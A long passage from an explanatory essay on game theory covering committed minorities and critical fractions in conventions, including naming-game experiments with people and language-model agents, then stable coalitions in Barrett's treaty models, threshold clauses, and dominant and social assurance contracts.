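Even an adopter that chose well may be tempted to defect when the time comes to act, because if its partner is about to cooperate, defecting would get it 1 instead of 2/3. Dean discusses Duncan MacIntosh's objection that a rational agent would go back to straightforward maximization at this point. Dean replies that if a policy is the best one for a situation, the arrival of that situation alone can't make it the wrong policy. That seems right, but it helps only agents that can hold to a policy. An agent that would abandon the policy at the last moment was never bound by it, and the better others can detect this, the less often it will find a partner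 to exploit.

Dean allows that a real change in the world could make restraint the wrong policy, for example if everyone became much harder to read. Suppose a fifth of the population are adopters and p is 90%. If non-adopters exploit them in 5% of meetings, the adopters do better than everyone else. If the exploitation rate rises to 20%, the threshold share rises to 28.6%, and the adopters would do better to give up their restraint.

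## When can a committed minority win over the rest?

In a *coordination game*, each agent does best by doing what the others do. Drivers don't much care whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, as long as everyone does the same. Such a shared practice is called a *convention*. People who insist on a different convention do worse at first, because they keep failing to match the people they meet. But they also make their convention slightly more worthwhile for others to adopt, and if there are enough of them, everyone else eventually switches.

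The *critical fraction* is the smallest share of committed agents that can win over the rest. Unlike Schelling's k, which concerns whether a group's members come out ahead, it concerns whether outsiders follow them.

### How a small group tips a large one

Suppose 1,000 agents all use the word B for an object, and then some of them commit to using A forever. In each round, every agent meets three others at random. In the next round, each uncommitted agent uses whichever word most of those three used.

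With 100 committed agents, an uncommitted agent has a 2.8% chance that at least two of the three it meets use A, so about 25 agents switch by chance. They may well switch back a round later, but until then other agents hear A from them too.

| Round | Share using A if 10% are committed | Share using A if 12% are committed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 16% | 26% |
| 20 | 17% | 36% |
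| 25 | 17% | 54% |
| 30 | 17% | 98% |

Let x be the share of agents using A and c the share who are committed. The chance that at least two of three random agents use A is 3x² − 2x³, so the share in the next round is

c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

The spread stalls if this equals x. For any x below 1, that happens when

x(1 − 2x) = c / (1 − c)

The left side has a maximum of 1/8, at x = 1/4. If c/(1 − c) is greater than 1/8, nothing stops the spread. The critical fraction is therefore 1/9, or about 11.1%.

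If the committed group is just below this size, at 10% of agents, A stops spreading when a sixth of the agents use it. Each committed agent then fails to match five out of six of the agents it meets for as long as it stays committed.

The critical fraction rises if agents consider more encounters, because a longer record is less likely to show a majority for A by chance. With twelve encounters instead of three, and a coin toss to settle ties, the critical fraction is about 24%. An agent that knew the exact shares would switch only when half the population used A.

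*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) presents the best-known model, in which agents can hold two opinions at once. A random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, the listener adds it to the one it has. If the listener already holds it, both agents drop any other opinion. An agent that believes only B therefore needs at least two encounters to give it up, because it must first hear A and then either hear A again or voice A to someone who already holds it. After hearing A once, the agent voices A half the times it speaks, so it already helps to spread A.

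The critical fraction in this model is 9.79%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still hold only the old opinion, and just above it nobody does. In a finite population even a smaller group wins eventually, but Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Above the critical fraction, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so a million agents take roughly twice as long as a thousand. Simulations on random networks gave similar results.

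### An experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the experimenters paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and saw only their own choices and their partners'.

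Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, most of the others switched. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% did. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by one person, and only the larger one won over most of the others.

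Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name that their recent encounters suggest will pay best. A memory of about twelve encounters predicted 80% of people's choices, and with that memory the model gives a critical fraction of 24.3% in large populations. This match is slightly weaker evidence for the model because they fitted the memory length to the same experiment. But the largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which still counts against the prediction of 10%, at least in this setting.

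The researchers don't expect the 25% figure to hold everywhere. Their participants had no attachment to any name, whereas people often care about their established customs. But when the researchers biased the people in their model towards the existing convention, the committed minority had to be only slightly larger.

### The convention and the network

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeated the naming game with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Populations of 24 or 48 agents chose between two letters, and each agent could see its last few encounters. The critical fraction ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2.

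Much of this variation comes from the conventions themselves. A population that starts without a convention tends to settle on a particular one of the two letters, called the "strong" convention (the other is "weak"), even if agents with no memory choose both equally often. The preference develops from how agents react to their encounters. In one population, after failing to match twice, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overturning a strong convention takes a larger minority, and in one case the population abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

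Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the critical fraction for many pairs of conventions in large populations. In one pair, a committed 3% of agents could switch the population in one direction, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. Some switches were impossible no matter how many agents were committed. In rare cases, a switch became easier if the population first moved to a third convention. The critical fraction therefore depends on both the current convention and the one replacing it, so a single figure for a whole population can be badly misleading.

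Whether a committed minority can win over the rest also depends on who the committed agents are. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents that chose words with the probabilities measured in four language models.

| Where the committed agents are | Median critical fraction, very uneven network | Median critical fraction, fairly even network |
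|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network, some agents have far more connections than others, so a committed agent with many connections reaches many more partners. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had found something similar for people who differ in how much they communicate. A committed minority made up of the most active people needs only about a tenth as many members to win over the rest as one chosen at random. The paper also found that partisan divisions made the existing consensus harder to overturn.

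A close-knit group can also keep its own convention with no stubborn members. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* that a group keeps its convention, whatever outsiders do, if each member gives enough weight to the rest of the group. In the simplest case, at least half of each member's contacts must belong to the group. Such a group could be a tiny share of the population.

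### When more committed agents make things worse

In all these models, committed agents make their own behaviour more attractive to others. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated a game in which they can do the opposite. Each of 900 agents either deceives, tells the truth, or tells the truth and also investigates what others say. One agent's gain is always the other's loss:

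- A deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller.
- An investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver.
- A truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, because only the investigator bears the burden of checking.

As in rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Agents tend to copy partners who do better, so the three strategies become common in turn.

Committing some agents to always telling the truth increased deception among the rest. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, deception peaked at 85.1% when 13% of the agents were committed truth-tellers. In networks where a few agents had very many connections, it reached 88.8% with only 2% committed. Committed investigators instead increased truth-telling among the rest, which peaked on the grid at about 66% when 29% of the agents were committed.

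The payoffs explain why. Suppose everyone meets everyone, and let d, t and i be the shares of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. On average, a deceiver gets 0.1t − 0.15i, a truth-teller gets 0.25i − 0.1d, and an investigator gets 0.15d − 0.25t. Since the shares add up to 1, deceiving beats telling the truth whenever i is below 20%, and investigating beats deceiving only while t is below 30%. If 30% of the agents are committed truth-tellers, investigating never does better than deceiving. The investigators die out, and without them deceiving always beats telling the truth.

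Song and colleagues found that both effects peaked and then weakened as more agents were committed, and concluded that more committed agents are not always better. Part of this decline may come from how they counted. In the fully mixed population, deception peaked at 70% with 30% of the agents committed, and truth-telling peaked at 80% with 20% committed. The paper describes these figures as shares of the uncommitted agents, but they are what one would get if every uncommitted agent had changed its behaviour and the shares were of the whole population. Beyond the peak, there would then be fewer agents left to convert. The counting method can't be the whole explanation, because in the networks with a few very well-connected agents, deception fell after its early peak and then rose again when nearly 30% were committed.

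The increase before the peak is easier to trust, and it matters more here. Adding agents who are honest with everyone and check nobody gives deceivers more partners to exploit. More adopters therefore don't always help, even when each of them behaves the way we would want everyone to behave.

### Why refusal and restraint spread less easily

An outsider gains by matching a common convention, but it may gain more by exploiting agents that restrain themselves than by joining them. The next table shows how much an agent would gain or lose by joining, using the earlier examples of the fishing boats and the 100 targets. For the new word, a match is worth 1.

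| Others who have joined, out of 99 | Using the new word | Switching to wider nets | Refusing the threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | −85 | −10 |
| 50 | 0 | −85 | −10 |
| 90 | 0.8 | −85 | 0 |

The new word becomes steadily more attractive as more agents use it, but switching nets never does, however many boats have committed to it. Joining the refusers benefits an agent only when they are exactly one short of the number they need. When there are fewer refusers than that, outsiders who copy whoever does better will keep paying the threatener. The 10% and 25% figures therefore can't tell us how many refusers it takes to stop a threatener. With the earlier numbers it takes more than 60%, and the refusers can't rely on the rest to follow their example.

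A convention can also outlast the agents who established it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added stubborn agents to a population of 50 language-model agents and later removed them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority opinion, and it stayed changed after they left. On a question about energy, the population went back to its old opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had been added. The new opinion lasted only where the agents' tendency to follow the majority outweighed their own leaning. A refusal binding lacks this advantage because it works only while enough targets keep refusing.

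Enforcement can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. In the earlier example, breaking the rule gains an agent 12, and each enforcer fines every violator 3 and spends 1 on each fine. Suppose that each of 100 agents must either break the rule or both obey and enforce it, perhaps because enforcers also penalize anyone who leaves the work to others. If m of the other 99 agents are enforcers and the rest break the rule, an agent gets 12 − 3m by breaking it and −(99 − m) by joining the enforcers. Joining is better once m is at least 28, and its advantage grows with each new enforcer. A committed group of 28 could therefore win over everyone else, just as committed speakers can.

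Suppose instead that agents can obey without enforcing. Four committed enforcers cancel a violator's gain, and a fifth makes breaking the rule worse than obeying it. The others then obey, but they have no reason to help impose the fines. The committed investigators had a similar effect, since most of the agents they influenced told the truth but left the checking to the investigators.

Two arrangements from earlier sections also reward outsiders for joining. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only with one another, so a committed group could draw in the rest if it were large enough for outsiders to gain by joining. When shops visibly refuse to pay a racketeer, he may turn to their neighbours instead, which gives the neighbours a reason to refuse too.

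A committed minority can also use enforcement to establish a rule that few people like. Song, Cvetkovic and Su (2025), in *Why Do Opinions and Actions Diverge?*, simulated agents who see what others do but not what they think, and who prefer not to stand out. When the researchers added a few committed agents, the population sometimes adopted the new norm and sometimes rejected it. In a third outcome, agents publicly upheld a norm they privately disagreed with.

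## Why would an agent stay out of a binding that would help it?

Each of the 100 targets in the earlier example would rather have 61 of them refuse to pay than have none refuse. But each target controls only its own decision, and a single refusal hardly ever changes what the threatener does.

### A bet on exactly 60 others

As before, a target that joins loses an extra 10 if too few others refuse, avoids a loss of 10 if its refusal is the one that makes the threatener stop, and is otherwise unaffected. We assume the threatener breaks even at 60 refusers and stops only when there are more than 60.

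Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that exactly 60 others join is greater than the chance that fewer do. Suppose a target thinks that each of the other 99 will join independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other target joins | Fewer than 60 join | Exactly 60 join | Average effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.9% | −9.7 |
| 60% | 51% | 8.1% | −4.2 |
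| 70% | 1.8% | 1.1% | −0.06 |
| 75% | 0.054% | 0.058% | +0.0004 |

A target benefits from joining only when each of the others is at least about 74% likely to join. At those odds, the refusal will almost certainly succeed without it, so the target gains at most about 0.0004 by joining. A target therefore has a strong reason to stay out if it doubts the others will join, and almost no reason to join even if it expects them to.

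The decision is a kind of assurance game. In equilibrium, either nobody refuses or at least 61 targets do. Any number in between is unstable. With 30 refusers, for example, each can save 10 by giving up.

Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, offer a way to compare such equilibria. The *critical mass* of a pattern of behaviour is the smallest number such that, when at least that many players follow the pattern, each of them does best to continue, whatever the rest do. It is 61 for universal refusal but only 41 for universal payment. If 41 targets pay, at most 59 refuse, so no payer can end the threats by switching to refusal.

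The *resilience* of a pattern is the number of defectors it can absorb, which equals the number of players minus the critical mass. Universal refusal can absorb 39 defectors and universal payment can absorb 59, so payment is more resilient. This order depends on the threatener's costs. If carrying out a threat cost the threatener 20 instead of 5, the critical mass for refusal would fall to 31, and refusal could absorb 69 defectors and payment 29.

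A threatener can also raise the critical mass by punishing harder. In Kalai and Kalai's example, 100,000 citizens might rebel, and a rebel who stays out of jail gains 2. If the government jails one random rebel for a day, that rebel loses 1, and rebelling is worthwhile once two people do it. If it jails 100 of them for a year, each loses 365, and rebelling is worthwhile only once 18,350 people do it. The government can punish only a limited number of rebels, so each new rebel makes the others safer. The refusers among the 100 targets don't become safer this way, since each loses 20 until the threats stop.

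The number of participants needed seems to affect whether people join. Kalai and Kalai cite a 2022 experiment by Kim, Min and Wooders in which fewer players joined a stag hunt when it needed more hunters to succeed.

### Once the threats have stopped

Suppose 70 targets have joined, the threats have stopped, and each refuser has to renew its binding every year. Renewing helps a refuser only if exactly 60 others renew. After a year without threats, the binding may well look pointless.

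If each refuser has a 10% chance per year of letting its binding lapse, perhaps by forgetting to renew it, there is a 16% chance that 60 or fewer will remain after one year and an 88% chance after two. Once that happens, the threatener returns, and the refusers who kept renewing lose twice as much as everyone else. A refuser who expects this has a reason to leave early.

A small renewal cost speeds this up. If renewing costs 1, any refuser gains 1 by leaving as long as more than 61 have joined, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium. Refusers would keep leaving until 61 remained. Each of them would then lose 9 by leaving, saving 1 but paying the threatener 10. The group could in principle hold at this size, but the next lapse would bring back the threats, and the 61 have a reason to stay only if they know how many of them there are.

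A permanent binding can't erode like this, but it makes joining too early much more dangerous, because a refuser could never leave and would lose an extra 10 every time the threatener came.

### Four members out of twenty

Adopters of a binding with a standing cost stay worse off than everyone else however well it works, unlike successful refusers, who pay nothing to renew. Suppose each of 20 agents can adopt a restraint that costs it 10 a year and brings every agent, including itself, a benefit of 3. Each adopter is then 10 a year worse off than each non-adopter, no matter how many agents adopt.

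| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | All 20 together gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 500 |
| 20 | 50 | – | 1,000 |

The viable size, meaning the smallest group whose members gain, is four. Whether the four stay together depends on what the other three do if one leaves. The ten fishing boats in the earlier example couldn't stay together, because a boat that went back to its old nets still benefited from the restraint of the other nine. But once that boat left, the other nine were losing 5 each and would have done better to go back to their old nets too.

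Economists who study treaties usually assume that the remaining members would do just that. In their models, each agent first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders do as they like. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, set out the two conditions for a stable coalition, which come from earlier work on cartels:

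- *Internal stability* means that no member gains by leaving. If one of the four leaves, the other three give up the restraint, so the one that left gets 0 instead of 2.
- *External stability* means that no outsider gains by joining. An outsider that becomes the fifth member gets 5 instead of 12.

A group of five fails the first condition. If one member leaves, the other four carry on, and the one that left gets 12 instead of 5. Every larger group has the same problem, because a member that leaves avoids the cost of 10 and loses only the 3 that its own restraint brought it, for a net gain of 7. In this kind of game, the stable size is the cost of membership divided by the benefit per member, rounded up to a whole number, so the smallest group that gains is also the largest stable one.

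The four members produce 200 of a possible 1,000 in gains. Among 100 agents with the same costs and benefits, the stable size would still be four, and those four would produce only 4% of the possible gains.

It's also unclear which four agents would join, since each would rather be one of the 16 outsiders. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that joining becomes a game of chicken. Each agent wants the others to join, but if too few do, it is better off joining itself. There are 4,845 ways to pick four agents out of 20, and identical agents have no basis for choosing among them. Suppose that they can't coordinate, so each joins at random, and that a group of fewer than four can drop the restraint without loss. In equilibrium, each agent then joins with a probability of about 5.6%, and the group reaches four members only about 2% of the time. Differences between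 agents make it easier to settle who joins, because those that gain most from the restraint are the obvious candidates.

### Why large treaties tend to add little

Scott Barrett, an economist, developed this theory to explain environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would without one. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, refined this result, finding that a stable treaty can include all of the world's 200 or so countries, but only if the total gains from cooperation are small.

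The 20 agents show why. The next table keeps the benefit at 3 and raises the cost of restraint.

| Cost to each member | Stable size | Total gain if all 20 join | Total gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 29 | 10 | 620 | 310 |
| 40 | 14 | 400 | 280 |
| 50 | 17 | 200 | 170 |
| 58 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

When restraint costs 58, even a group of 19 would lose by restraining themselves. Each of the 20 members knows that the agreement will collapse if it leaves, so they all stay, but each gains only 2. When restraint costs 10, any four members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a fifth can leave without ending the agreement. The results are better in the middle of the table, where half of the agents join and secure half of the possible gains.

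The gains from a treaty can also be small because countries would have acted without it. Barrett thinks this was true of the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The benefit was so large compared with the cost that each industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty was still needed to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't signed.

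So far each agent has only chosen whether to restrain itself. If members also choose how much, a larger group requires more of each member, which makes leaving more tempting. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives an example with ten countries from Barrett's early work. Without a treaty, each country reduces its pollution by 40 and gains 3,800. If three countries sign one, each of them reduces its pollution by 120 and gains 4,600, while each outsider gains 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would gain only 5,600, so it stays out. The treaty raises the total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. With costs and benefits of this form, a stable treaty never has more than three members, however many countries there are.

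Making the binding harder to break wouldn't help. In Barrett's model, most countries stay out even when he assumes that those who sign always keep their promises. The worst a member can do by cheating is act as it would if it had left, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating.

Real treaties have more members than this theory might suggest. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental treaty has 25 members, and more than three quarters have over five. This doesn't refute Barrett, since large treaties may require little of their members. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 35 countries committed to emissions only 5% below 1990 levels on average. To settle the question, we would need to know what the members would have done without the treaty. FAO makes the same point about the 1992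 convention on biological diversity, which almost every country signed.

### Can repeated play make the group larger?

Suppose the 20 agents face the same choice every year. They could agree to restrain themselves until one of them breaks the agreement, and then never to do so again. An agent that broke it would gain 7 that year and lose 50 in every later year, so a patient agent would keep to it. In the pollution example from FAO, such an agreement holds for any number of countries as long as they value next year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

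Barrett objects that the agents wouldn't carry out the punishment. After one agent defected, all 20 would prefer to forgive it and start again, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. He therefore looks for punishments that the punishers would want to carry out. In the punishment he uses, the defector makes amends by restraining itself for a year while nobody else does. With 20 agents, the other 19 would forgive the defector at once, because each could get 50 by forgiving and would get 3 during that year by punishing. With four agents, the punishers would go through with it, because each would get 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving. Four is again the largest number that can sustain full cooperation, and Barrett shows that no other punishment would do better under his assumptions.

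### Looking further ahead

The standard model assumes that an agent thinking of leaving expects all the others to stay. In the full group of 20, the agent therefore expects to get 57 by leaving instead of 50 by staying. But if leaving is attractive to one agent, it may also be attractive to the next.

Suppose agents leave whenever they expect to end up better off, and never come back. Groups of five, six or seven would shrink to four, because an outsider gets 12 when there are four members, while a member of a group of seven gets only 11. But each member of a group of eight gets 14, so nobody would leave, since the group would then shrink to four and the agent that left would get only 12. By the same reasoning, groups of 12, 16 and 20 are also stable. An agent that left the full group of 20 would expect it to shrink to 16, and would end up with 48 instead of 50.

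Sakamoto and Traeger, in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, build this kind of foresight into a general model of voluntary agreements. In their model, coalitions are much larger than the standard model predicts, and its constraints leave no way to make some agents better off without making others worse off.

Only a difference of 2 holds the full group of 20 together, though. If an agent thinks there is more than a 22% chance that the other 19 would stay, it does better on average by leaving. Foresight helps only if agents are confident that others have it too.

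### Waiting for the missing member

Members can also respond to an absence by delaying the agreement. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) studies this with the same structure of costs and benefits as the 20 agents. Suppose everyone expects all 20 to sign a permanent agreement, but one stays away. The other 19 can sign without it and get 47 each every year, or they can wait, get nothing this year, and get 50 each every year once it joins.

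If the other agents value next year's gains at 95% of this year's, waiting for the absent agent is worth 950 to each of them and signing at once is worth 940. They therefore wait, and the absent agent gains nothing by staying away. At 90%, signing at once is worth 470 and waiting is worth 450, so they sign without the absent agent, which then enjoys the benefits without committing itself.

In general, a group of size m can hold together if

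c/b ≤ m < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

where c is the cost of membership, b is the benefit per member and δ is the value of next year's gains relative to this year's. With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, the possible sizes are 4 and 5 if δ is 50%, anything from 4 to 13 if it is 90%, and anything from 4 to 20 if it is 95%.

This depends on the agents being able to sign only one agreement, and on all of them expecting the absent agent to join next year. If that agent were known for never joining, the others would have no reason to wait for it. The group of four also remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, so a small agreement may form if everyone expects one. Kováč and Schmidt find that this changes if the agents who are supposed to join are picked at random each year. Signing then means giving up the chance to be an outsider later, so agents that are patient enough will sign only a large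 agreement.

### Signing for a shorter time

Harstad and Marco Battaglini model countries that choose how long their agreement will last. The countries promise to limit their emissions, but each decides for itself how much to invest in clean technology. A country with more of this technology will have to accept a stricter limit in the next agreement, so countries invest little when the current one is about to end.

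If an expected member stays out, the others sign for one period only and wait for it to return. Because the agreement is so short, they all invest less, and the absent country suffers from the extra pollution. The prospect of this can be enough to keep it in. With 20 countries, full participation is possible if they value the next period at least about 81% as much as the current one, provided that clean technology is neither too cheap nor too expensive compared with using less energy. But a more complete binding can attract fewer members. If the countries can also bind themselves to invest, or if someone fixes the length of the agreement in advance, Harstad finds that at most three will join.

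Eichner and Kollenbach, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that this result depends on how long investments take. If countries can use a cheap technology in the same period in which they pay for it, they have no reason to stop investing before an agreement ends. A short agreement then does the absent country little harm, and large coalitions fall apart. They note that solar and onshore wind plants take less than two years to build, while offshore wind farms take 4 to 13 years.

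Members can also attract others by asking less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a coalition can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. This fits Barrett's view that large treaties tend to be modest.

The other replies show that large and demanding agreements are possible, but only when the remaining members respond in the right way when an agent stays out. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that small changes in how the negotiations work lead to very different results in models like theirs and Battaglini and Harstad's. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive.

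### Students in groups of ten

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory of stable coalitions on students in groups of ten. In each round, students had 60 seconds to decide whether to join an agreement to produce a good, and could see how many others had already joined or declined. They couldn't talk to one another, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round. Students started each round with 8 experimental dollars, worth 80 cents, and each unit of the good gave each of the ten students 3 more. If too few joined, nobody produced anything.

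The experimenters set the required number of members at the stable size the theory predicts. In the first version, producing a unit cost a member 7, so the required number was three. In the second, it cost 15.08, which raised the number to six. In the third, production again cost 7, but members could cheat by not producing. Each member paid 8.08 for an inspector to discourage this, so the agreement again needed six. Each version had 52 group rounds.

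| Version | Members required | Agreements that formed | Average members when one formed | Average units produced over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 3 | 96.2% | 4.26 | 4.10 |
| High cost | 6 | 61.5% | 6.19 | 3.81 |
| Low cost plus inspection | 6 | 53.8% | 6.68 | 2.46 |

When the agreement needed only three members, more students joined than the theory predicts, even though each extra member lost 4 by joining. When it needed six, almost four in ten attempts failed, although each of the six members would have gained about 3 if the agreement had formed. McEvoy and colleagues say that groups in most similar experiments reach the required number between 50% and 70% of the time. Identical people who all want to be outsiders seem to have trouble settling who will join, even when they can watch each other decide.

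Cheating was also common. Members gained only 4 by cheating and faced an average penalty of 4.8 (the inspector caught 80% of cheats and fined them 6), yet 31.6% of them cheated. Barrett argues that an agreement that can keep its members can also keep them honest, but this result suggests that doing so takes more than a small financial incentive, at least with students. Members who kept their word earned 7.67 on average, about the same as the 8 they would have earned with no agreement.

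*The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) describes a laboratory test of Barrett's model of repeated play. One prediction tested was that the number of cooperators doesn't depend on group size. The experiment followed the model's assumptions as closely as possible but gave very limited support to its predictions.

These experiments suggest that the predicted stable size is a poor guide to how many members an agreement should require, but small groups playing for a few dollars without being able to negotiate are weak evidence of what governments would do. McEvoy and colleagues also ran a version with inspection in which the agreement took effect only if all ten students joined. Although a single refusal could block it, agreements formed significantly more often than when six members were enough, and the students produced more. Members cheated about as often as under the six-member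 rule.

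## Which rules for joining can get a binding past its threshold?

In 1874, miners at Kimberley in South Africa pledged to stop paying taxes, but the pledge would bind them only once 400 men had signed it. *Ask People to Vow to Resist*, a guide for tax resisters, quotes the pledge. A *threshold clause* is a term like this one, which makes a commitment take effect only once a stated number have signed.

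The 100 targets could also adopt a binding with a threshold. Suppose they can sign a promise to refuse the threatener's demands, and the promise binds the signers only if at least 61 targets sign. If fewer sign, the signers pay like everyone else.

| | Fewer than 60 others sign | Exactly 60 others sign | More than 60 others sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signs** | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Doesn't sign** | −10 | −10 | 0 |

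A target that joined too early without the clause lost 20. The clause ensures that signing is never worse than not signing, so a target can sign even if it doubts that the others will.

But if signing is any trouble, a target may still leave it to others. If signing lowers a target's payoff by 1, it is worthwhile only when there is more than a 10% chance that exactly 60 others sign. If the other 99 decide independently and each signs with the same probability, that chance is at most about 8%. It helps if the targets decide in a fixed order and can see the count. The first 39 can then decline, and the last 61 will all sign because the quota can't be met without every one of them.

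### Building a dike

Threshold clauses are an old idea in the economics of public goods, where a contract with such a clause is called an *assurance contract*. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps build it gets 900 if the others help too, and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays home gets 950 if the others build it and 0 if they don't.

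If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up, nobody risks losing the 100. But anyone who expects enough others to turn up without him would still rather stay home and get 950 than work and get 900. The mayor can fix this by starting work only if everyone in town signs up. Then nobody can leave the work to others, but it's possible that no one will sign up. If signing up requires a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects even one other person to stay home will stay home too.

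Agents are much more tempted to stay out of a restraint with a standing cost than out of a refusal binding. In the last section, the stable coalition had only four of the 20 agents. If a clause required all 20 to take part, an agent that left would end the agreement and lose its gain of 50 a year, so it would stay.

This works only if the others would really give up when one agent refused. If they would rather sign a new agreement without that agent, as the less patient agents in the last section did, the agent can safely stay out.

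### Paying people when the quota is missed

Tabarrok's solution, the *dominant assurance contract*, pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others did. He gives a small example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). A public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to produce it if all ten agree to pay $80. If anyone declines, the entrepreneur collects nothing and pays a bonus to those who agreed. With a bonus of $5, each person faces these payoffs:

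| | All nine others agree | At least one other declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | $20 | $5 |
| **Declines** | $0 | $0 |

Agreeing is better whatever the others do. If all ten see this, they all agree and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

When the contract needs fewer than everyone, some free riding returns. Tabarrok shows that exactly as many people as necessary then sign, and the rest get the good without contributing. But expecting the contract to fail no longer makes it fail, because anyone who expects that will sign to collect the bonus. Suppose a sponsor promised the 100 targets that each signer would get a bonus of 2 if fewer than 61 signed. The bonus would more than make up for the trouble of signing, and the sponsor would owe at most 120, since it would pay at most 60 signers.

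The entrepreneur has to know roughly how much people value the good. Tabarrok finds that if the price is higher than that, the number who agree is exactly one short of the quota, and everyone who agreed collects the bonus.

Even a well-informed entrepreneur may not raise much money from a large crowd. Tabarrok considers people whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best quota is about half of them, and the contract succeeds about half the time. Before the cost of the good, the entrepreneur's expected profit is the lowest valuation at which people agree (about 1/2), times the quota, times the chance that exactly the quota agree. This is about 2 for 100 people, who value the good at 50 in total, and about 20 for 10,000 people, who value it at 5,000. The formula implies that profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, although Tabarrok writes that it is proportional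 to that number.

This profit depends entirely on the chance that every signature is needed, and that chance shrinks as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money unless someone can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes largely from the contract's inventor, Tabarrok, and his collaborators. Tabarrok cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the provision of public goods. He says in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that bonuses also worked in the experiments he has since run with Cason and Zubrickas.

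### Keeping the names secret

A threshold clause postpones the duty to refuse, but a threatener who can see the signatures may punish the first signers anyway. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) studies what he calls a *social assurance contract*, which keeps the names secret until enough people have signed. In his example, an administrator will publish a letter on a controversial subject once 200 university staff have signed it, and will otherwise destroy it.

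In Cashman's model, people benefit from speaking publicly but face retaliation, which gets lighter as more people speak. Some people, the *vanguard*, will speak whatever the others do. The rest are unsure how many others will speak. Cashman shows that someone exactly undecided between speaking and staying silent should treat every level of participation by the rest as equally likely.

Suppose the vanguard is 20% of the population and retaliation reduces a speaker's payoff by 1 minus the share who speak. A speaker loses 0.8 if only the vanguard speaks and nothing if everyone does. The average loss from signing an open letter is 0.4, so people sign only if speaking is worth at least 0.4 to them.

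Now suppose the administrator publishes the names only if 70% sign. The average loss when the letter appears is then 0.15. Signing also takes effort worth 0.06, which is wasted if the letter never appears. It appears in 37.5% of cases, so the benefit in those cases has to cover another 0.16 (0.06 divided by 0.375). Speaking must therefore be worth at least 0.31 to a signer. People who value it between 0.31 and 0.4 will sign the secret list but not the open letter.

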